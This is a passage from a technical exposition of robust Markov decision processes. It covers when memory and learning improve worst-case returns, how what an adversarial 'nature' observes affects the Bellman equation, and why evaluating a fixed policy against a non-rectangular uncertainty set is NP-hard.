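When nature is static, the same transition kernel applies throughout, so every transition is evidence about which kernel it is. A policy with memory can use that evidence, unlike a stationary policy. If the uncertainty set is closed and either sa-rectangular or both s-rectangular and convex, using the evidence does not improve the best worst-case return. Without those conditions, it can nearly double that return.

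### Learning from one trip

In this version of the earlier example with Start, Good and Bad, p can only be 0 or 1. If p = 1, action a₁ always leads to Good and a₂ always leads to Bad. If p = 0, it is the other way round. Nature picks one of these two kernels before play starts, and γ is still 0.9. Grand-Clément adapted this version from an example in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025).

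Tossing a fair coin on every visit to Start is still the best stationary policy, because for any other mixture nature can choose the kernel under which the more likely action fails. The policy's worst-case return is ½ · γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37, as before.

Now let the decision maker toss the coin only once. If the first trip ends in Good, they take the same action on every later trip, and if it ends in Bad, they take the other action on every later trip. The first trip reaches Good half the time, and all the others reach it for certain. Under either kernel the return is

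γ ( ½ + γ²/(1 − γ²) ) = 4.29.

Nature knows this policy in advance, but that doesn't help it, because it must commit to one of the two kernels and a single trip reveals which one it chose.

No policy can do better. Any policy plays a₁ on the first trip with some probability x, and nature can choose the kernel under which that trip succeeds with probability at most ½. Even if every later trip succeeds, the expected return is at most the value given by the formula above. A decision maker who knew p from the start would earn γ/(1 − γ²) = 4.74, which is 0.45 more than any policy can guarantee without knowing p.

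In this example, memory improves the worst-case return more than randomness does. Consider a deterministic policy that always tries a₁ first, and then repeats or switches. In the worst case, nature makes the first trip fail, and the policy's return is 3.84, still far above what the coin guarantees.

The cost of learning matters less when the future counts for more. With γ = 0.99, the policy that learns earns 49.25 out of a possible 49.75. Wang and colleagues design a learning policy for a static nature that comes close to the best possible return as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, grows. But patience cannot make up for a mistake that is final. Suppose that Bad is a dead end with no further rewards. The policy that learns then earns half of what full knowledge would earn, however close γ is to 1, because half the time the first trip ends the game. (It still does much better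 than the best stationary policy, which has to survive the coin toss on every trip. With γ = 0.9 the two earn 2.37 and 0.76.)

### When the time step is enough

The policy that learns is not Markovian. At step 2 the decision maker is back at Start whatever happened earlier, so they cannot tell from the current state and time step which action worked. They have to remember which action they took and where it led.

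Knowing the time does not raise the guarantee above 2.37 here. A Markovian policy fixes in advance the probability xₙ of playing a₁ on trip n, counting from zero. Its return is Σ γ²ⁿ⁺¹xₙ if p = 1 and Σ γ²ⁿ⁺¹(1 − xₙ) if p = 0. These two sums add up to γ/(1 − γ²) = 4.74 for every choice of the xₙ, so the smaller one is at most 2.37.

Keeping track of time can replace randomising. Each trip has a discounted weight γ²ⁿ⁺¹, and on each trip the decision maker takes whichever action has the smaller total weight so far. If γ² is at least ½, the two totals end up equal, and this fixed schedule guarantees 2.37 without randomness, even if p could be any number between 0 and 1. More generally, Wang and colleagues show that a decision maker who may not randomise can gain from using more than the current state, even when the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular.

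Sometimes a policy needs to remember only the time step. In the example with the irrational answer, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.845. Suppose again that p can only be 0 or 1, and let the decision maker play a₁ at the first step and a₂ from then on. If p = 1, the first step reaches s₁, for a return of 1. If p = 0, the first step stays in s₀ and the second reaches s₁ by the more valuable action, which is worth 2, or 1 after one step of discounting. This policy therefore guarantees 1, which is the most any policy can guarantee, because no policy earns more than 1 when p = 1.

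This Markovian policy works because a decision maker still in s₀ after playing a₁ can conclude that p = 0. In the other example, both outcomes lead back to Start, so the evidence is lost unless the decision maker records it.

### Why convexity matters

The set with two kernels is s-rectangular, since only the rows for Start are unknown. It is not convex, because it leaves out the average of its two members, the kernel with p = ½. If nature may choose that kernel too, it can make both actions lead to Good half the time. Neither action is then better, so there is nothing to learn from the past, and every policy earns exactly 2.37. The guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37, and the coin is optimal again.

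The kernel with p = ½ differs from a lottery between the two original kernels. If nature secretly tossed a coin once to fix p at 0 or 1 for good, the learner would discover the result on the first trip and still earn 4.29. With p = ½, the outcome is drawn afresh on every trip, so past trips carry no information about the next one. The lottery and the average are equivalent for a decision that comes up only once, but they differ when the same state comes up again.

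Adding all averages of its rows to an s-rectangular set does not change the worst-case return of any stationary policy. Against such a policy, nature's one-step problem is linear in the rows it chooses, so an average of rows is never worse for the decision maker than the worst of those rows. Adding the averages can lower the worst-case return of a policy with memory, as it does here. A modeller who makes the set convex to simplify the mathematics may be assuming away the possibility of learning.

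Between these extremes, learning helps less as the candidate kernels become harder to tell apart. Suppose p can take either of two values that add up to 1. After a single trial, the decision maker settles on a₁ if the coin picked a₁ and it led to Good (probability ½p) or if the coin picked a₂ and it led to Bad (also ½p), which gives a total probability of p. Each later trip then reaches Good with probability p² + (1 − p)².

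| Candidates for p | Coin on every trip | One trial, then repeat or switch | Knowing p in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2.37 | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.37 | 3.60 | 4.26 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 2.37 | 2.68 | 3.32 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

In the middle rows, a single trial sometimes points to the wrong action, and a decision maker who kept count over several trips could get closer to the values in the last column.

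The number p² + (1 − p)² is never below ½. So if p can be anything from 0 to 1, the policy that learns guarantees 2.37, the same as the coin, and earns more than the coin at every p other than ½. Both policies are optimal under the worst-case criterion, which therefore gives no reason to prefer the policy that learns.

Wang and colleagues credit Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem with the 2013 counterexample for the setting of the two-kernel example, where the policy may randomise and depend on the past, nature is static, and its uncertainty set is s-rectangular but not convex.

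Wang and colleagues classified 36 combinations of assumptions by whether the Bellman equation still gives the right value. The assumptions cover what each side can observe, whether the uncertainty set is s-rectangular or sa-rectangular, whether it is convex, and whether the decision maker may randomise. Wherever the equation fails, the decision maker can use more information than nature can, for example because the policy depends on the past while the kernel stays fixed. If nature could choose p again before every trip, the result of the first trip would be no evidence about p on later trips.

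They constructed their counterexamples by thinking of the decision maker as playing a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to find the best one by playing them.

### A convex set where memory still helps

If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the best policy may need memory even when the set is convex. Grand-Clément proves this with an example that has two states, s₀ and s₁, two actions and a single unknown number p between 0 and 1. Whatever the current state and action, the next state is s₀ with probability p and s₁ otherwise. The uncertainty set is convex, but it is not s-rectangular, because the same p applies in both states.

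Each action is a bet on the next state. Action a₁ is a bet that the state will stay the same, and the reward is 0 if that is right and −1 if it is wrong. Action a₂ is a bet that the state will change, and the reward is 1 if that is right and −1 if it is wrong. Play starts in s₀.

Let x and y be the probabilities with which a stationary policy plays a₁ in s₀ and in s₁. The expected reward for one step is

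- 1 − 2p + (3p − 2)x in state s₀,
- 2p − 1 + (1 − 3p)y in state s₁.

With x = y = ⅔, both equal −⅓ for every p that nature can choose, so the policy loses a third of a point per step. Its return is −1/(3(1 − γ)), which is −3.33 for γ = 0.9.

Every other stationary policy has a lower worst-case return. If p = 1, the process never leaves s₀, where the reward is x − 1 per step, so any x below ⅔ does worse. If p = ⅓, the reward in s₁ is −⅓ for every y and the reward in s₀ is ⅓ − x, so any x above ⅔ does worse. So x must be ⅔, and the same reasoning with p = 0 and p = ⅔ shows that y must be ⅔.

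A policy with memory can treat an early state as a sample and use it to predict later states. Grand-Clément's policy plays a₁ with probability ⅔ at steps 0 and 1, and records the state at step 1. From step 2 on, it always bets that the next state will be the recorded state. For example, if it recorded s₀, it plays a₁ in s₀ and a₂ in s₁.

Betting on s₀ at every step loses (1 − p)² per step on average, and betting on s₁ loses p². The policy makes the first bet with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is

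p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is at most ¼, which is less than ⅓. For γ = 0.9, the policy with memory has a worst-case return of −2.66, compared with −3.33 for the best stationary policy. Grand-Clément shows that a policy with memory does better than the best stationary policy for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

One sample gives only a crude estimate of p. A decision maker who knew p could also play a₂ in both states, which loses (1 − 2p)² per step on average. The smallest of p², (1 − 2p)² and (1 − p)² is never more than 1/9. So if γ is close to 1, the decision maker could take the time to estimate p carefully and reduce the loss per step from a third to about a ninth.

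If nature could pick p separately for each state, it would choose ⅔ in s₀ and ⅓ in s₁. Both actions would then be worth −⅓ in both states, and no policy could do better than −3.33. These choices would limit the decision maker in the same way that p = ½ does in the example with Start, Good and Bad. Nature cannot make them because p has to be the same in both states.

More generally, memory cannot help if the uncertainty set contains a kernel under which no policy earns more than the best return a stationary policy can guarantee over the whole set. A closed, convex s-rectangular set always contains such a kernel, by the minimax argument. The two-kernel set lacks one because it isn't convex, and the betting example lacks one because its set isn't rectangular.

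Goyal and Grand-Clément showed that some deterministic policy is optimal when every row is a weighted average of a few unknown distributions and the reward depends only on the current state and action. With such rewards, the same next states, those with low values, are bad for every state and action, so a single distribution can be the worst for all of them. The betting example has a single unknown distribution, but the result does not apply because the reward also depends on the next state. In s₀, a₁ does better if the next state is s₀ and a₂ does better if it is s₁, so no single p is worst for both.

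In an ordinary MDP this distinction does not matter, because one can replace each reward with its expected value. When the kernel is unknown, that expected value is unknown too.

### The best policy always exists

For some uncertainty sets, then, no stationary or Markovian policy is optimal. Grand-Clément proves that an optimal history-dependent policy nevertheless exists for every non-empty uncertainty set, even if the set is not convex, rectangular or closed.

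Let V be the least upper bound on the worst-case returns of all policies, and take a sequence of policies whose worst-case returns approach V. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action after each finite history. There are countably many finite histories, so some subsequence has every probability in the list converging. The limits form a policy π.

We still have to check that π guarantees V. Under any fixed kernel in the set, discounting makes the return depend almost entirely on the first steps, and only finitely many of the policy's action probabilities affect those steps. The returns of the policies in the subsequence therefore converge to the return of π. Each of those returns is at least that policy's worst-case return, and the worst-case returns approach V. So π earns at least V under every kernel in the set.

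A single policy with memory can be optimal from every known starting state, because the history includes the starting state and the policy can follow whatever is best from there. This does not work when the starting state is random, and a uniformly optimal policy may not exist even among policies with memory.

The only decision that matters in Grand-Clément's counterexample is whether to accept a gamble in state Y. In state X, the decision maker's best action earns 1 − p on average, where p is between 0 and 1. In state Y, declining the gamble earns 0 and accepting it earns 2p − 1 on average. If play always starts in Y, the decision maker should always decline, because p might be 0. If a fair coin decides between X and Y, always declining guarantees only 0, because p might be 1. Accepting the gamble half the time guarantees ¼ for every p, because a higher p lowers average earnings in X by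 as much as it raises them in Y. The right way to act in Y therefore depends on whether play might have started in X, and remembering the past does not help the decision maker determine this.

### How much memory is needed

A policy can stop using its memory after a finite time and still be nearly optimal. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards from step H onwards are worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in total. The decision maker can therefore follow an optimal policy for the first H steps and any stationary policy after that, and lose at most this amount. Keeping this bound at or below 0.1 requires H = 44 for γ = 0.9 and H = 688 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9, each further factor of ten in accuracy takes about 22 more steps.

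In the two-kernel example, a decision maker who learns from the first trip but goes back to tossing a coin from step 44 on guarantees 4.26 instead of 4.29.

Grand-Clément remarks that this is not very practical, because H grows without limit as the permitted loss shrinks. The number of histories is a more serious obstacle. With S states and A actions, there are S · (S · A)ᵗ possible histories at step t. For three states and two actions, a table covering the first 44 steps needs about 10³⁴ entries.

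That is the size of a table with a separate entry for every possible past, but a good policy may need far less memory. In the two-kernel example, the decision maker has to remember only which action works. In the betting example, Grand-Clément's policy remembers one state. Both examples are small enough that it is easy to see what to remember. In a larger problem, someone would first have to find a short summary of the past that is good enough to act on, and computing one can be intractable.

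## What changes if nature can switch models during play?

A dynamic nature can pick a new kernel from the uncertainty set 𝒰 at every step, so what the decision maker learned from earlier steps may not apply to the next one. In the two-kernel example, a policy that adapted after the first trip guaranteed 4.29 against a static nature. If nature can swap the kernels between trips, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, which tossing a coin on every trip achieves.

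Letting nature switch models makes it a stronger opponent but usually makes planning easier. A static nature must use the same kernel in every state and at every step, which can prevent the decision maker from solving the problem one state at a time. Switching removes some or all of this restriction, depending on what nature has observed when it chooses.

### What nature sees before it chooses

Every dynamic nature in this section knows the policy and, unless stated otherwise, all past states and actions. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases by what else nature has seen when it picks the kernel for the current step:

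- the current state and the action just taken,
- the current state but not the action,
- neither.

Extra information never hurts nature, so the best guaranteed return cannot rise as nature sees more. A static nature is weaker than all three because a dynamic nature can also repeat one kernel forever. So a policy that guarantees some return against a dynamic nature guarantees at least that return against a static one.

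### Why seeing the state brings back the Bellman equation

In the three-state example from the survey by Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number x between 0.1 and 0.4 can determine three probabilities: x for action a in state 0, y = 2x for action b in state 0, and z = x in state 2. A static nature picks one x for the whole process. A dynamic nature that sees the state can use x = 0.1 whenever the process is in state 0 and x = 0.4 whenever it is in state 2. The process then behaves as if x were 0.1 and z were 0.4, although no kernel in 𝒰 has that combination.

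This nature is still bound by y = 2x because it chooses both numbers before it sees the action. A nature that sees the action first can choose x = 0.1 after a and x = 0.4 after b, so the process behaves as if x were 0.1 and y were 0.8.

If nature sees only the state, only the combinations of rows that 𝒰 permits in each state matter. Joining these across states in every possible way gives the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒰. In the example, z becomes free to take any value from 0.1 to 0.4, while y = 2x still holds. If nature also sees the action, only the rows permitted for each state-action pair matter, and joining them in every possible way gives the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains 𝒰. Then y is also free to take any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

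The Bellman equation holds again for any closed 𝒰. When nature sees only the state, v* again denotes the fixed point of the operator T, which is built from one-step games. In each game, the decision maker commits to a mixture of actions before nature picks the rows.

The decision maker can guarantee v* with a stationary policy that plays the best mixture from the one-step game in each state. Whatever kernel nature picks, the expected reward from the step plus γ times the expected v* of the next state is at least v* of the current state. Summing these inequalities over all steps, with discounting, gives an expected return of at least v*.

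No policy can guarantee more than v*, even if it uses memory. The mixture in state s may then depend on the past, but nature has seen the same past and knows the policy, so it knows the mixture and chooses the rows that are worst for that mixture. That holds each step to at most v*, and the same addition holds the whole return to at most v*.

The second half of this proof does not require a single kernel that works against every policy, as it would if nature were static. So 𝒰 need not be convex, and stationary policies suffice here even for the two-kernel set. If nature also sees the action, the same argument applies with a separate minimum for each action, and a deterministic stationary policy is enough.

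Grand-Clément shows that planning against a nature that sees the state and the action gives the same guarantee as planning against a static nature over the sa-rectangular superset. If nature sees only the state, the same holds for the s-rectangular superset, provided that superset is convex.

One can also start from the dynamic problem and treat the static one as a special case. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) sets up a game with finitely many steps in which nature picks a kernel for each state. Working backwards from the last step gives Bellman equations for this game without assuming rectangularity.

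They then looked for conditions under which switching gains nature nothing. If at each step one kernel is the worst for every state and action, given the values of the next states, nature has no reason to use different kernels in different states. The static and dynamic problems then have the same value, and some deterministic policy is optimal. An sa-rectangular set always contains such a kernel, but other sets can too. For example, if a weaker drug is worse at every stage of an illness and under every treatment, nature makes the drug as weak as possible throughout, whether or not nature can switch.

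Li (2025) reports in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the two authors also proved a near converse. If a static problem has Bellman equations, it reduces to the dynamic problem, and one can replace its uncertainty set with an s-rectangular one without changing the best value or the best policy.

### When nature chooses before seeing the state

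If nature has not seen the current state, it must choose one kernel for all states at once. This does not weaken nature when 𝒰 is s-rectangular, because it can choose the worst rows for the decision maker in each state separately and combine them into one permitted kernel. If 𝒰 is not s-rectangular, the rows that do the most harm in one state may come with rows that help the decision maker in another, so nature has to guess the current state.

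Switching still gives this nature a large advantage over a static one, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and only one action. Staying in the same state earns 1 and changing state earns 0. One kernel sends the process to s₀ from either state, another sends it to s₁ from either state, and 𝒰 contains both kernels and all their averages. Play starts in s₀. A dynamic nature can alternate between the two kernels so that the state changes at every step and the return is 0. A static nature must keep one kernel from 𝒰 throughout, and with γ = 0.9 the lowest return it can force is 4.99.

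Nature could do this without seeing the state because it could work out where the process was. In general it has only a belief, meaning a probability for each state, so its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a player acts on incomplete information about the state. Here, when nature chooses again, it has seen the previous state s and action a and knows which kernel P it used, so its belief about the current state is the row P(· | s, a).

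Let w(b) be the lowest return that nature can force on a fixed stationary policy π when its belief is b. It satisfies

w(b) = min over P in 𝒰 of Σₛ b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) [ r_P(s, a) + γ w(P(· | s, a)) ],

where r_P(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s under P. Grand-Clément proves that this equation has a unique continuous solution when 𝒰 is closed, and that nature has a best reply that depends only on its current belief.

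If 𝒰 is a list of K kernels, with S states and A actions, at most K · S · A different beliefs can arise after the first step. Finding the worst case for a stationary policy then means solving an ordinary MDP with at most K · S · A + 1 states, including one for the starting belief. If 𝒰 is infinite, there may be infinitely many beliefs.

### An example with four kinds of nature

The decision maker, too, may need more than a stationary policy when nature has not seen the state. Grand-Clément shows this with two kernels, P₁ and P₂, and four states: s₀, s₁, Good and Bad. Play starts in s₀ or s₁ with equal probability, and it never leaves Good or Bad. The only reward is 1 for moving from s₀ to Good. The discount factor is ½, and each move is certain once the kernel and the action are known:

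| State and action | Next state under P₁ | Next state under P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, action a₁ | Good | Bad |
| s₀, action a₂ | Bad | Good |
| s₁, either action | Bad | s₀ |

In s₀ the decision maker and nature play matching pennies. In s₁ the action makes no difference, but P₁ ends the game, while P₂ lets the decision maker reach s₀ and play there one step later. So nature has a reason to prefer P₁ at the start, when it does not know which state the decision maker is in.

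Let z be the probability of playing a₁ in s₀ at step 0. If nature picks P₁, the decision maker earns 1 only by starting in s₀ and playing a₁, for a return of z/2. If nature picks P₂, starting in s₀ is worth 1 − z, and starting in s₁ leads to s₀ at step 1. Nature then knows that the decision maker is in s₀, because P₂ always leads there from s₁. The decision maker's best response is to randomize evenly between the actions, which is worth ½, or ¼ after discounting. The return under P₂ is therefore (1 − z)/2 + ⅛. Both returns equal 5/16 at z = ⅝.

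A stationary policy has to use the same z at both steps. Its return under P₁ is still z/2, but if nature begins with P₂, the second visit to matching pennies is now worth only the smaller of z and 1 − z. For z above ½, the return is

(1 − z)/2 + (1 − z)/4 = 3(1 − z)/4.

This equals z/2 at z = ⅗, which guarantees a return of 3/10. For z at or below ½, nature can hold the return to ¼ by picking P₁. A stationary policy falls short of 5/16 because it cannot favour a₁ while nature is unsure of the state and then choose evenly between the actions once nature knows it.

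In the same example, a nature that sees the state always uses P₁ in s₁, so only a start in s₀ can earn the reward, and the coin guarantees ¼. If nature also sees the action, it can block every move to Good. A static nature is the easiest to play against. If the decision maker starts in s₁ and reaches s₀, the kernel must be P₂ and will remain P₂, so playing a₂ earns the reward for certain. The return under P₂ becomes (1 − z)/2 + ¼, and z = ¾ guarantees ⅜.

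| Nature's position when it chooses | Best guarantee | Best guarantee of a stationary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and the action | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the state only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees neither, but can switch | 0.3125 | 0.3 |
| Commits to one kernel before play | 0.375 | 0.3 |

The policy that guarantees 5/16 is Markovian. It needs no memory beyond the time step because every move in this example is certain, so nature always knows the state from step 1 onwards. From then on, a stationary policy is enough, as it would be against a nature that sees the state. When moves also depend on chance, nature can remain unsure of the state throughout.

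### Which pairings keep the Bellman equation

The three cases above differ in what nature sees at the current step. Wang and colleagues instead varied what each side remembers: the whole past, the state and time step, or only the current state. They classified the nine resulting pairings in four settings, for 36 combinations in total, all with sa-rectangular or s-rectangular sets. They left out other sets because a Bellman equation typically does not hold for them.

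Of the 36 combinations, 31 have a Bellman equation that gives the right value in every instance. In particular, all nine pairings work if the set is sa-rectangular, and all nine work if it is s-rectangular and convex and the decision maker may randomise. The five failures are in the remaining two settings, among the three pairings in which the decision maker remembers more than nature:

| Decision maker uses | Nature uses | Non-convex s-rectangular set, randomising allowed | Any s-rectangular set, randomising forbidden |
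|---|---|---|---|
| Whole past | State and time step | Holds | Can fail |
| Whole past | State only | Can fail | Can fail |
| State and time step | State only | Can fail | Can fail |

The "Holds" in the first row may be surprising, since the decision maker there has memory and nature does not. But nature knows the policy and can change kernels on a fixed schedule. For each state and time step, it can work out how often the policy will take each action, averaged over all the histories that lead there, and pick the rows that are worst for that average. That average is itself a mixture the decision maker could have chosen, so even with memory the decision maker can do no better than v*.

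This fails when randomising is forbidden, because the average of several fixed actions is not a fixed action. Wang and colleagues give an example in which play begins with a chance move to one of two harmless states, each with probability ½. Play then repeats a choice like the one at Start, except that Good earns 1 and Bad earns −1. One policy always plays a₁ if the opening move led to one harmless state and a₂ if it led to the other. It never randomises, but a nature that does not remember the opening move faces each action with probability ½. The policy's return is 0, while the Bellman equation for deterministic policies gives −3.84 when γ = 0.9.

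Wang and colleagues note that many papers on learning robust policies from data assume a static nature but justify their Bellman equation by citing Iyengar, whose main results concern a nature that can change its choice at each time step. This mismatch is harmless for sa-rectangular sets, since all nine pairings in the classification have the same value, but it could lead to a policy that is far from the best when the set is s-rectangular and non-convex.

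### Which nature is the right model?

A dynamic nature is easiest to justify when the transition probabilities change over time. Demand for a product, for example, can follow a different distribution each day, and Wang and colleagues suggest letting nature's choice depend on the state and time step in such cases. They recommend letting it depend on the whole past when the model omits something important. If a hidden variable influences the system, its behaviour will seem to depend on the past even though the full system has no memory. They also give the example of software that learns to bid in second-price advertising auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, and then has to bid in first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own. Competitors may adapt to its past bids, and their strategies may be too complex to model in full.

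What nature should see at each step also depends on the application. For a self-driving car at a junction, turning left and turning right lead to different roads with separate uncertainties, so Wang and colleagues consider an sa-rectangular set reasonable. In inventory control, such a set would let nature make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, so they prefer a nature that sees the stock level but not the order. Even that may let nature see too much, because customers usually don't know the stock level either. If the demand distribution responds to neither stock nor orders, nature moves before seeing the state, and the Bellman equation over states can fail.

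When the kernel is fixed but unknown, a dynamic nature misdescribes the problem, and its main advantage is that it makes computation easier. Li notes that if the set of kernels is convex and has a fast membership test, one can compute in polynomial time the best policy against a dynamic nature that sees the state. Against a static nature, finding the best Markovian policy is NP-hard even with two kernels. Li believes the difficulty arises because a static kernel links the probabilities in different states.

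In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément warn that policies can be highly conservative when nature picks the worst case separately in each state. The best policy against a dynamic nature does not need to learn, and the loss from not learning can grow with the horizon. In the two-kernel example with γ = 0.99, the coin guarantees 24.87, about half of what learning from one trip guarantees if the kernel is fixed.

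The loss depends on how often play returns to the same state. If the set is s-rectangular, the decision maker may randomise and no state comes up twice, then a static nature can do as much harm as a dynamic one. Its single kernel contains a separate choice for every state, and each choice is used at most once. When a decision recurs hundreds of times under fixed probabilities, assuming a dynamic nature rules out the learning that would help most.

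## Why is it hard to find the worst case for a fixed policy?

Finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, even if the uncertainty set is convex and every state offers only one action. With one action per state, an MDP is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states according to a table with one row per state. The problem is then to find the lowest return over all tables in 𝒰. If the set is s-rectangular, nature faces an ordinary MDP, which can be solved efficiently. The difficulty arises when the set links the rows of different states.

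People also need to evaluate a fixed policy for its own sake. In *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, Goh, Bayati and colleagues (2018) compared colonoscopy with FIT, a stool test, as ways of screening for colorectal cancer. With the best estimates of the transition probabilities, FIT led to 510 diagnoses of regional cancer (cancer that has spread nearby) per 100,000 people, against 651 for colonoscopy. But as the uncertain probabilities varied, the figure for FIT ranged from 418 to 709, so its worst case was above the estimate for colonoscopy. They could compute this range because they assumed a structure close to rectangularity, and they proved that relaxing the assumption slightly makes the problem NP-hard.

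### Turning a network into a Markov chain

Their proof is a reduction from the Hamiltonian-cycle problem. Take a network of one-way links with N points, choose one of them as home, and build a robust MDP as follows:

- Each point is a state with a single action, and the process starts at home.
- Nature chooses the transition probabilities, but the process can only move along links.
- The probabilities of leaving each state sum to 1, as in any kernel. The probabilities of entering each state, one from every other state, must also sum to 1.
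- Each step spent at home earns 1, and every other step earns 0.

In the table of probabilities, every row and every column therefore sums to 1. These conditions are linear, so the average of two permitted tables is also permitted and the set is convex. (If no table meets the conditions, which a linear program can check quickly, the network has no round trip.)

The worst kernel brings the process home as rarely as possible. A full tour of the network brings it home every N steps, for a return of 1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ). Goh and colleagues prove that no permitted kernel has a lower return, and that some kernel reaches this value if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

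For example, take a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4, where corner 1 is home and the process can travel along each side in both directions. With γ = 0.9:

| Kernel | Time between visits home | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Tour of all four corners | Always 4 steps | 2.91 |
| Two separate loops, 1–2 and 3–4 | Always 2 steps | 5.26 |
| Turn either way with probability ½ at every corner | 4 steps on average, but irregular | 3.13 |

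### Why no kernel beats a full tour

Let L be the number of steps from one visit home to the next. Each time the process comes home, it starts afresh, so the return R satisfies R = 1 + E[γᴸ] · R, which gives

R = 1/(1 − E[γᴸ]).

Nature therefore wants E[γᴸ] to be as small as possible, which means long trips.

The column condition limits the average trip to at most N steps. Imagine one unit of sand on every state, and let each state pass its sand on in the proportions given by its row. Every state gives away one unit and, because its column sums to 1, receives one unit, so the sand stays evenly spread. The process can therefore always get back home, since any group of states that it could enter but never leave would gain sand. In the long run, the process also spends an equal share of its time in each of the m states it can reach from home, counting home itself. It is at home 1/m of the time,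 so the average trip takes m steps, and m is at most N.

Next, γᴸ is a convex function of L, so its average is at least its value at the average L. This is Jensen's inequality. For instance, if trips take 2 or 6 steps with equal probability, the average of 0.9² and 0.9⁶ is 0.671, while 0.9⁴ is 0.656. Combining the two facts,

E[γᴸ] ≥ γᵐ ≥ γᴺ, and so R ≥ 1/(1 − γᴺ).

Grand-Clément adapts this proof and reaches a correct bound, but treats the time of the k-th return as k times the time of the first, which is right only if all trips take equally long.

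### Why only a tour reaches the bound

If some permitted kernel has a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), then both inequalities above are equalities. So m = N, and because the function is strictly convex, every trip takes exactly N steps.

Any N-step route that the process can follow from home back to home is a Hamiltonian cycle. If the route passed through some point twice before returning home, the process could skip the loop between the two visits and get home in fewer than N steps, which is impossible. So the N points on the route are all different.

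Conversely, if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the kernel that follows it has a single 1 in each row and each column, so nature may choose it. The worst-case return is therefore at most 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists, and a fast method for evaluating policies could be used to determine whether one exists. Converting the network into a policy-evaluation problem is also fast. With γ = 0.9, for example, the threshold is a fraction with about N digits. The problem is therefore hard even for a fixed discount factor that is not close to 1.

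According to Goh and colleagues, Borkar, Ejov and Filar had proved in 2009 that a Hamiltonian cycle exists exactly when some permitted table always returns the process to its starting state after N steps. Their proof was more complicated and relied on slightly perturbing the tables. It continued a line of research that restates the Hamiltonian-cycle and travelling-salesman problems as problems over convex sets. Filar's *Controlled Markov Chains, Graphs, and Hamiltonicity* (2006) surveys the earlier work.

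### The column condition links the states

Without the column condition, each row would have its own constraints, so the set would be rectangular and nature's problem would be an ordinary MDP. In the square, nature would send the process from 1 to 2 and then back and forth between 2 and 3 forever, for a return of 1. In any other network, nature would send the process into a loop that avoids home if it could reach one. Otherwise, it would take the longest route home, which is easy to find when there are no such loops.

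The column condition rules out this trap because state 2 would receive probability 1 from state 1 and another 1 from state 3. In the square, the probabilities of moving from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 2 must sum to 1, so choosing one fixes the other. Nature therefore can't choose the worst transitions for each state separately.

Goh and colleagues show that ignoring the links between rows still gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, but the bound can be loose. In the square it is 1, while the true worst case is 2.91.

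Grand-Clément points out that the return depends on the policy and the kernel in similar ways. Finding the best policy for a fixed kernel is easier than finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy because the decision maker can always choose separately in each state, while nature here cannot. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) prove in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for a closed convex set of kernels, the Bellman equation gives the right worst-case return for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set is s-rectangular, meaning that nature can also choose separately in each state.

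### Why a convex set is not enough

When a function and the set it is minimised over are both convex, any point where the slope is zero is a minimum, and standard algorithms find one efficiently. Here the set of kernels is convex, but the return is not a convex function of the kernel. In the square, the clockwise and anticlockwise tours both have a return of 2.91. The kernel halfway between them, which turns either way with probability ½, has a return of 3.13, whereas a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

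The slope at this midpoint is zero in every permitted direction, because swapping corners 2 and 4 leaves the square unchanged. An algorithm that follows the slope downhill could therefore stop there, although both tours are worse for the decision maker.

The worst case is hard to find because the return depends on products of successive probabilities. For example, the chance of completing a tour is a product of four entries of the table. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the return is a ratio of polynomials in these entries.

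The return can also be non-convex over a rectangular set, but there the Bellman equation reduces finding the worst case to solving a linear problem in each state.

Checking only the corners of the set (the kernels that are not averages of others) does not help either. In the Hamiltonian-cycle construction, the corners are the kernels that split the network into separate loops. If every point links to every other, ten points give 1,334,961 corners, and twenty give about 9 × 10¹⁷.

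The worst kernel need not be a corner. In an earlier example with two states and one action, staying in the same state earns 1, and the probability of moving to s₀ is p from both states. With γ = 0.9, the corners p = 0 and p = 1 give returns of 9 and 10, but the worst kernel has p = 17/36 and gives 4.99.

### The theorem of 2013

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluating a fixed policy is hard. As Li and colleagues restate the theorem, it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a stationary policy's worst-case value is beyond a given threshold when the uncertainty set is a non-rectangular polytope. A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear constraints, and "strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Grand-Clément and colleagues also credit the hardness of evaluation to Le Tallec's 2007 thesis.

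The 2013 proof starts from 0/1 integer programming. An instance has variables x₁, …, xₙ that can each be 0 or 1, some linear constraints on them, a weight for each variable, and a limit on the total weight of the variables set to 1. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies the constraints and stays within the limit.

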